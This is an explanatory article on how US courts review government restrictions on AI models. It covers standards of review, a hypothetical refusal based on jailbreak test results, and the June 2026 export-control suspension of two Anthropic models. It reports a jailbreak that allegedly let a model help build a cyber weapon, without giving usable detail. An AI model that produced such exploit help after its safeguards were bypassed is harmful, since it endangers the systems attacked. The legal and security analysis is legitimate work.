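# How courts review decisions to restrict or refuse AI systems

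## Who can refuse an AI system, and how closely courts look

A government restricts or refuses an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it stops or limits the system's release, sale, export or official use. The company affected can usually ask a court to review the decision. Judges in the United States rarely consider the whole question of whether they would have made the same choice. How much narrower their review is depends on the statute the officials acted under and the part of the decision the company challenges. Few of the relevant rulings concern AI, and the main ones that do are about military purchasing. Most of the law comes from other fields, such as car safety, disability benefits and parole, and lawyers apply it to AI by analogy.

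### Five decisions that look alike

Courts do not normally review a developer's decision to hold back its own model, because that is a business decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute under which US courts review the actions of federal agencies, does not apply to companies. In practice the boundary is blurred, because much of current US policy on new models runs through agreements. Six technology chief executives signed an accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA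 Resources* reported that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a company that waits because officials asked it to has a real grievance against the government, but may struggle to identify a decision that a court could review.

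An agency that excludes a product from its own purchases acts as a customer, but one with unusual powers. A supply-chain-risk designation allows an agency to exclude a supplier's products from government systems and contracts, but it does not take them off the general market. Axios reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after a dispute over the government's access to its models. Congress could also exclude products by statute. One pending bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) from government devices.

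The Commerce Department can also require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. It can impose that requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that a given export now needs a licence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that the department resorted to an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. The Hungarian outlet Mandiner reported the remark in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu was promoting his own bill and called the department's manoeuvre awkward, so this is a critic's account.

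The government can therefore refuse an export licence, but no federal agency issues licences to release general-purpose models domestically. AI products that count as medical devices are an exception. Several bills would add federal controls on release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. MeriTalk also described the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covered an older proposal that would make deployment conditional on testing at the Department of Energy.

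The power to order a model already on sale withdrawn also exists only in bills. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of safety requirements for the most advanced models, found that federal proposals to suspend or shut down dangerous systems had not become law. The state laws it covers, including those of California and Illinois, require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits. Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

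Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model and would bar any agency from suspending one on its own authority, according to a Reuters report carried by the Iranian agency Mehr News in *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The drafting choice matters in litigation because a model is off the market while the developer sues if an agency can act alone, but normally stays available until the agency succeeds if it must first persuade a judge.

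### Standard of review, standard of proof, burden of proof

Three legal terms are easy to confuse here. The standard of proof is how sure the original decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of review is how closely a court examines someone else's decision.

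The FRONTIER Act, an unenacted bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the full July 2026 text. The threshold is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The bill's text does not tie "adequate evidence" to a particular probability.

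The developer could go to court only after the Secretary had made the provisional order final. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The judge could set it aside only if the judge found it arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but in court the developer would have to show what was wrong with it. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two original sponsors, has since put forward a revised version of the bill, so these terms may change.

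An official may be allowed to act only on facts that are more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. A court reviewing the official's finding for substantial evidence applies a lower standard. It requires more than a scintilla of evidence but less than a preponderance, as the federal district court for the Southern District of California said in *Korngold v. Saul* (2019), a disability case. A judge may therefore have to uphold a finding that the judge thinks is probably wrong.

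### The scale

Preclusion is at the bottom of the US scale. It means that a statute removes some or all court review of a type of decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, no court could review a provisional order before a final order, except to hear a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The next level is "some evidence", a test from prison and parole cases. A single reliable item in the record is enough to meet it if that item supports the conclusion. The record is the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided, and a reviewing court normally looks at nothing else.

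Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the usual test for agency decisions. A court asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave reasons that fit the evidence. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required car makers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1981 it withdrew the requirement. By then, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that an owner could permanently detach, and the agency concluded that it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use. The Court sent the matter back to the agency.

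They agreed that a court must not substitute its judgment for the agency's. But the agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its explanation is too implausible to be attributed to a difference of view or to expertise.

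How the Court treated the evidence bears directly on tests of AI models. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them at more than twice the usual rate. The agency discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The Court accepted this, since it is for the agency to judge how far a study generalises. But it did not accept a bare appeal to "substantial uncertainty". Officials may act under uncertainty, but they must explain the evidence they have and, generally, why they acted before looking for more. The agency had also not considered keeping the rule and requiring only airbags, though it still regarded airbags as effective. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons for this in court, but the Court would judge the decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made it.

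There is still no settled view of how demanding this review should be. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a park, the US Supreme Court called for a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts but a narrow ultimate standard. Pierce (2026), in *The Choice Between a Textual Approach and a Pragmatic Approach*, describes the State Farm ruling as a demanding version of a duty that courts have enforced for over a century. All nine justices in State Farm faulted the agency for saying nothing about airbags, but they split on detachable belts, where four thought its explanation was good enough.

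Substantial evidence is the test that Congress usually prescribes where an agency has held a formal hearing. It is less demanding than its name suggests, requiring only enough evidence that a reasonable person, looking at the whole record, could accept it as supporting the finding. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court applied the test to a disability claim by Michael Biestek, a former carpenter. The agency had denied him benefits for part of the period he claimed because a job-market expert testified that the economy held 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that someone in his condition could do. The expert had relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. Six justices held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, and wrote that the threshold "is not high". A well-qualified expert who explains her method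 and answers questions can meet the threshold without producing her data, although testimony that is "feeble, or contradicted" may fall short. A regulator could plausibly cite this case to keep secret the prompts its testers used to break a model's safeguards.

Both tests involve deference, which means that the court accepts a decision-maker's judgment on a point it might have decided differently. In de novo review, at the top of the scale, the court decides the question afresh, without deference. This is rare for questions of fact in challenges to agencies, but it has been the rule for the meaning of statutes since the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which courts had for forty years accepted any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and may treat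 the agency's view as informative but never as binding.

The ruling left the other standards of review unchanged. The Court noted that the APA provides for deferential review of agency policymaking and factfinding. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion, judges decide the limits of that discretion and then check only for reasoned decision-making within them. Bolinder (2026) insists that a court must identify the agency's legal authority and its limits for itself before it applies the State Farm test. For AI, the question of legal authority could matter more than disputes over test results, because most of the statutes that agencies might use against a model were written before such models existed.

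### One refusal at every level

Under a hypothetical statute, a regulator may refuse to approve any model that poses a serious danger to the public. A developer applies for approval and the regulator refuses. The regulator's file contains a report in which testers tried 200 times to get dangerous instructions out of the model and succeeded 6 times, or 3% of the time. It also contains a second test, in which 1,000 attempts produced no dangerous instructions, and the regulator's own finding that a model already on sale gives such instructions at the same 3% rate. The refusal letter relies on the 200-attempt report and doesn't mention the other evidence.

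If the statute appears to preclude review, the judge decides only whether it does and whether the developer's claim fits an exception, such as one for constitutional claims. If review is precluded and no exception applies, the judge dismisses the case without reading the file, even if the 200 attempts were made on the wrong model.

Under the "some evidence" test, the judge reads the file and looks for one reliable item that supports the refusal. The six recorded successes meet that requirement. The 1,000 failed attempts do not change this, because the judge does not weigh one test against the other, and the model already on sale is irrelevant. The developer's best hope is to attack the report's reliability, perhaps by showing that the testers kept no transcripts or used an outdated version, and if that fails, the refusal stands.

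The developer would probably win under arbitrary-and-capricious review, at least at first, because the regulator had a contrary test five times the size of the one it relied on and did not mention it. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the results, so the two teams must have tested differently, and the letter contains no explanation of the difference. The regulator could fix this quite easily by adding one. If skilled testers had produced the 6 successes in long conversations, while the 1,000 attempts were single automated questions, the regulator could reasonably decide that the smaller test better represents what a determined attacker would do, and a judge who follows State Farm would be very reluctant to disagree.

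The regulator will find it harder to explain why the other model is still on sale. If a 3% failure rate is too dangerous in one product, the regulator needs a reason for tolerating it in another. Perhaps the new model's instructions are more detailed, or the regulator has no power to withdraw products that are already out. Either reason might be enough, but it has to appear in the decision itself, not for the first time in a lawyer's brief. The developer might also argue that the regulator never considered approving the model with an extra safeguard. That argument is strong if the statute already provides for conditional approval. It is weak if the developer thought up the safeguard for the lawsuit, because the Court in State Farm did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative. If the developer wins at this level, the judge usually sends the case back, and the regulator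 can refuse again with better reasons.

Under the substantial evidence standard, the outcome depends on exactly what the regulator found. If it found that people can get dangerous instructions out of this model, a court would uphold the finding, because a reasonable person could accept six documented successes as support for it, even knowing of the 1,000 failures. After Biestek, the regulator's refusal to disclose the successful prompts would not by itself change that result. If the regulator instead found that this model is more dangerous than what people can already buy, a court would reject the finding, because the only evidence in the file on that point is the regulator's own comparison, which shows equal rates.

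Lawyers tend to consider substantial-evidence review stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review, but on the narrower finding the developer does worse under it. A judge who checks only whether the evidence is sufficient has less reason to fault a letter that explains little. A well-advised developer would challenge both the evidence and the explanation wherever the statute allows.

A judge reviewing the facts de novo would hear both teams of testers, decide whom to believe, and perhaps want a third test. Because the judge would owe no deference, the result would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the government has to show that serious danger is more likely than not, it probably loses on this file, because it has not explained the 1,000 failures and has left a comparable model on the market. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, it probably loses, because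 it has no answer to the six successes.

Any court that can hear the case would decide afresh what "serious danger" means. The regulator may read the term to cover any model that gives out dangerous instructions, while the developer will say that it covers only danger the model adds to what already exists. Since Loper Bright, the judge must choose between these readings without deferring to the regulator. The same issue arises in the FRONTIER Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not otherwise publicly available", according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If anyone can buy a model that gives the same instructions at the same rate, a judge might well conclude that the help is publicly available. The refusal would then fail on the law, even if the 200-attempt report is alarming.

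## The case for keeping courts out: export controls on AI models

If the regulator in that example had used export law, the developer would probably have lost without any judge comparing the two tests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and it removes most court review of the Commerce Department's actions under the Act. In June 2026 the department used the Act against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No statute expressly lets officials withdraw a general-purpose model from sale, but both models were offline worldwide within hours.

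The argument for keeping courts out of export controls on AI models starts from the claim that a judge's mistake could do more lasting harm than an official's. Officials who wrongly block a model deprive its developer of revenue and its users of a tool, but they can restore access later. If a judge wrongly restores access, attackers may use the model to break into a hospital or an electricity grid, and no later ruling can undo that. The risk is greater because a hosted model is either on or off while the parties argue, so a judge's first emergency ruling, made within days and on little evidence, may in practice decide the dispute.

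Some of the evidence may also be secret. If an intercepted message shows that a foreign intelligence service is using a model to prepare an attack, officials cannot tell the developer without risking their source, and a judge who hears only the public part of the case will underrate the danger. A court could also end up making foreign policy, for example by ordering Commerce to readmit Canadian users but not Chinese ones, and it could not bargain with either government. An older National Academies study of the previous export statute accepted that the executive branch has legitimate interests here, but still favoured more judicial review, as long as courts kept to questions that were not political.

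### The June 2026 order

The voluntary review set up by the executive order of 2 June was mainly about models' hacking abilities. At the end of the month, officials had still not published its procedures or definitions (HSF Kramer, 2026). On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

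At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

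Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that he did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a more specific allegation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account the company refused.

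Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company later examined Amazon's report, in which the model had also written code to demonstrate how one vulnerability could be exploited. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. Whether they resolve the government's concern depends on what a jailbreak report can prove about a model's other abilities.

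Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, without a licence. Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the letter announcing this, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them. Public access to Fable 5 returned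 the next day.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from other departments. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but nobody outside government can judge without seeing the assessment.

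These events partly support the case for excluding courts. Negotiation ended the ban in 18 days, faster than most lawsuits. It also got the government things a judge could not have ordered, including earlier access to future models and computing capacity for its tests. The argument from secrecy looks weaker. The public evidence came from a private company's researchers, and Anthropic was able to check it, though officials may also have had classified intelligence about foreign users.

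The argument that wrongly allowing a model does more harm than wrongly restricting it also needs qualifying, because cybersecurity defenders use these models too. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, lost access to the systems while it was evaluating them. A wrongful ban can therefore stop people from finding and fixing security holes.

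### What Congress removed and what it left

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from most of the APA, so Commerce can make rules without giving notice or inviting comments. Courts cannot apply the arbitrary-and-capricious or substantial-evidence tests, because both come from APA section 706, which the exemption covers. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, but it based that rule on section 706 too, so the decision probably does not help a challenger. The two exceptions to the exemption concern penalties. In principle, a company could disobey the letter and get a formal hearing when Commerce tried to fine it, but it would also risk criminal prosecution.

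A company can still argue that Commerce acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. Such claims are very hard to win, as the federal appeals court in Washington showed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (opinion by Katsas, 2022). Commerce had concluded that a Chinese textile mill used forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which bars foreign companies from receiving most US exports. The mill denied using forced labour. It also argued that the section of ECRA creating the list mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights.

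That argument was respectable by ordinary standards. But an ultra vires challenger has to show that Congress removed review by implication rather than expressly, that no other route to review exists, and that the agency plainly broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The judges decided the case on the last condition. Elsewhere, ECRA includes human rights among its purposes, and another provision lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act unless some law prohibits it, which none did here. The judges added that they owed the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security. The mill argued that the test should be easier because Congress had removed only APA review, but the court had just rejected that argument in a case brought by FedEx.

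FedEx challenged Commerce's power to penalise it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules, and it also lost (Justia, *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2022). Both decisions came before Loper Bright, but the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that ultra vires review remains very narrow.

In practice, good evidence hardly helps a developer in Anthropic's position. Anthropic's tests on eight other models resemble the comparison with a rival product in the earlier example, and that comparison might well have defeated the refusal under State Farm. In an ultra vires case, the tests would show at most that Commerce got its facts wrong, and Katsas wrote that an ordinary dispute over findings of fact is not enough.

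A developer's challenge would be stronger if it rested on a flat prohibition in the Act. For example, ECRA bars Commerce from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China is such a fee. A court could decide whether it is without reviewing any judgment about the security risk.

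Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. Dong relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's discretion. A developer could argue that 90 minutes' notice and no hearing denied it due process, or that officials were punishing it for its views. The second argument would have some support. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came, as Rozenshtein notes. But Hegseth's reaction does not prove why a different department issued the order.

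### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals. Both categories are hard to apply to Anthropic's customers, who send prompts to its servers and get answers but do not receive the model.

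A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the part that most clearly counts as technology. Because they stay on Anthropic's servers, a control on weights alone would apply to foreign employees who work with them directly but not to ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that it might also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Commerce's past positions favour the critics. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the cloud industry has relied on since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In them, the bureau consistently held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something about the technology.

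The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on its responses. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities in this way. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, there looks to be little difference between using the model and receiving it. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is a good reply on the text of the regulations but less persuasive on the purpose of export controls, because a distilled model can be useful to a foreign military even if it reveals nothing about how Anthropic built the original.

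Commerce could instead claim authority to control the models' answers. Anthropic plainly releases those answers to users, and an answer that contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, may itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such item. To justify a complete ban on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. This is the same factual dispute as the one about the jailbreak, and a court reviewing an ultra vires claim would barely examine it.

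Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would extend export controls to remote use. They ask why the bill would be needed if Commerce already had the power. The appeals court rejected a similar argument in the textile case. The mill had cited a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing, and the judges held that an unenacted bill could not create a clear and mandatory limit on existing law.

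A judge free to read the law afresh would probably agree with the critics that access is not a release. Under the ultra vires test, however, Commerce would have the better chance, because most of the rules against it were made by the department, not by Congress. These include the advisory opinions, the 2016 rule, the exclusion for object code, and the regulation on military-intelligence users that Lutnick cited. That regulation covers a defined set of countries, but he applied it to foreigners everywhere. In the textile case, the judges doubted that an agency can ever act ultra vires by breaching its own regulations. The Act itself does define an export to include a release of technology, but Commerce did not break a statutory prohibition by stretching that definition.

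A challenge to the procedure is more promising, because a statutory duty to consult is much closer to a clear command than the meaning of "release" is. Lutnick also relied on section 4817, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they said the section requires. Commerce would presumably answer that interim controls are meant to take effect before a long process ends. The members also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and offered to hear the answer in a classified meeting if necessary.

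### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension may never catch up. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking enforcement while the case continued.

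According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US economic sanctions. The sanctions statute forbids the government to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption protected the model and its answers. But Lutnick had relied on ECRA, so the argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on its sanctions powers.

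Legion's APA claim had to overcome section 4821, which exempts functions exercised under ECRA from the APA. Legion could have argued that if access is not an export, sending the letter was not such a function. But that argument would let any challenger avoid the exemption by disputing the government's reading of the Act, and the textile mill could have made it too.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal, or on whether lifting it had made the case moot (left the court with nothing to decide). One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but Legion only argued that this had happened and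 did not prove it.

If Legion had continued its case, the government could have cited a D.C. Circuit decision to argue that the case was moot. The State Department had a policy of refusing a company's applications for arms-export licences, and ended it in 2007 while the company's appeal was under way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Legion could have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) in response. In that case, the government removed a man from its No Fly List after he sued, but the US Supreme Court let his case go on because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Lutnick's statement on 26 June that he could readjust the controls if circumstances changed would have helped Legion argue that the government might reimpose them. Even so, a restriction that lasts 18 days will usually be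 over before an appeals court can decide whether it was lawful.

### Requests instead of orders

The government can avoid even this much scrutiny by making a request instead of issuing an order, because a company that complies, even reluctantly, has little to challenge in court. In late June, officials reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, according to HSF Kramer. Axios reported that OpenAI said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

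Under the APA, courts can generally review only final agency action. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A request to delay a launch while officials examine a model meets neither condition on its face, since the developer may legally refuse, so it is too early to sue at that stage. If the developer refuses and Commerce sends an is-informed letter, the action is probably final, but section 4821 then removes APA review, which largely bars the developer from suing.

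A challenge can also rest on the First Amendment, because a constitutional claim does not depend on the APA. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, who had urged insurers to stop doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The justices held unanimously that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress someone's speech, and that the NRA's allegations, if true, described coercion. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's power over the company, the wording of the request, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

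Some of this fits the pressure on AI developers. Commerce had just shown that it could take a model offline in an evening. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. That was after the reported request to OpenAI, so it is better evidence of how officials see later requests than of what they threatened in June. The comparison is harder to make on speech, because Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group over its political advocacy, whereas officials worried about hacking can say that they want to limit what a tool does, whatever views anyone expresses with it.

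*Vullo* shows that someone other than the target of the pressure can sue. The insurers went along, and the NRA brought the case. A customer who lost early access to a model might try the same thing, but would have to prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, led to the restrictions. Causation is even harder to prove when an AI developer describes its staged release as a sensible precaution.

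Anyone thinking of suing would first need to know what officials and companies have agreed. The White House says it completed the voluntary review framework on 1 August, but it has described the contents only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued on 1 September to enforce the request and asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

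Courts review an agency's refusal to release records much more closely than they review an export order. ECRA exempts export controls from several sections of title 5, but not from section 552, the Freedom of Information Act. When an agency withholds a record, the judge decides de novo whether it may do so, and the agency must justify its refusal. The government can still withhold properly classified material, and judges usually give considerable weight to its explanations of the security risk.

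## The case for deferring to the government's security judgment

Judges also give great weight to security officials' explanations in cases that Congress allows courts to hear. They read the evidence but are slow to reject the government's predictions of harm. Supporters argue that officials have experience and secret intelligence that judges lack, that nobody can prove a danger before it happens, and that voters can remove a president who misjudges one. Most of the legal authority for this deference comes from three US Supreme Court decisions. None of them concerns AI, and their reasons for deference differ.

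### Clearances, terrorist groups and a travel ban

The Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines, citing his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance and followed the required procedures, but not whether the denial was justified.

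The majority reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how a person will behave, and that an outside body without the relevant expertise cannot sensibly re-examine it. It also relied on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief and on a mismatch between two standards of proof. Officials grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so they resolve doubts against the applicant. The board would have required the Navy to justify the denial by a preponderance of the evidence, which would have resolved many of those doubts in the applicant's favour. The Court left Congress free to provide for closer review.

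*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) involved American activists who sought nothing from the government. They planned to teach two groups on the State Department's terrorist list, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. A federal statute made that training a crime. Because the statute restricted speech, the Court applied a demanding test, but the government still won six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. He reasoned that evidence about such groups is hard to obtain, and that the government need not wait for proof of harm before acting to prevent it. He added that judges must not abdicate their role. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority had come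 close to doing so, because the government had produced no specific evidence that this kind of teaching would help terrorists.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a presidential proclamation restricting entry by nationals of several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The challengers argued that security was not the real reason for the policy and cited Trump's remarks about Muslims. The majority considered the remarks but asked only whether a legitimate security purpose could reasonably explain the policy. It noted that several agencies had reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travellers and that the immigration statute gave the President very wide discretion, and it declined to replace the executive's predictions with its own.

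A developer would much rather have a court follow Humanitarian Law Project than Egan. Chief Justice Roberts at least examined the government's reasons in Humanitarian Law Project, while the Egan majority barred the reviewing body from considering the merits at all.

The opinion in Trump v. Hawaii also contains a warning against such deference. In it the Court repudiated *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which had accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had known of intelligence reports that contradicted that claim but had not told the justices. Judges who accept a forecast because they cannot see all the evidence behind it are unlikely to notice if that evidence is bad.

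### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

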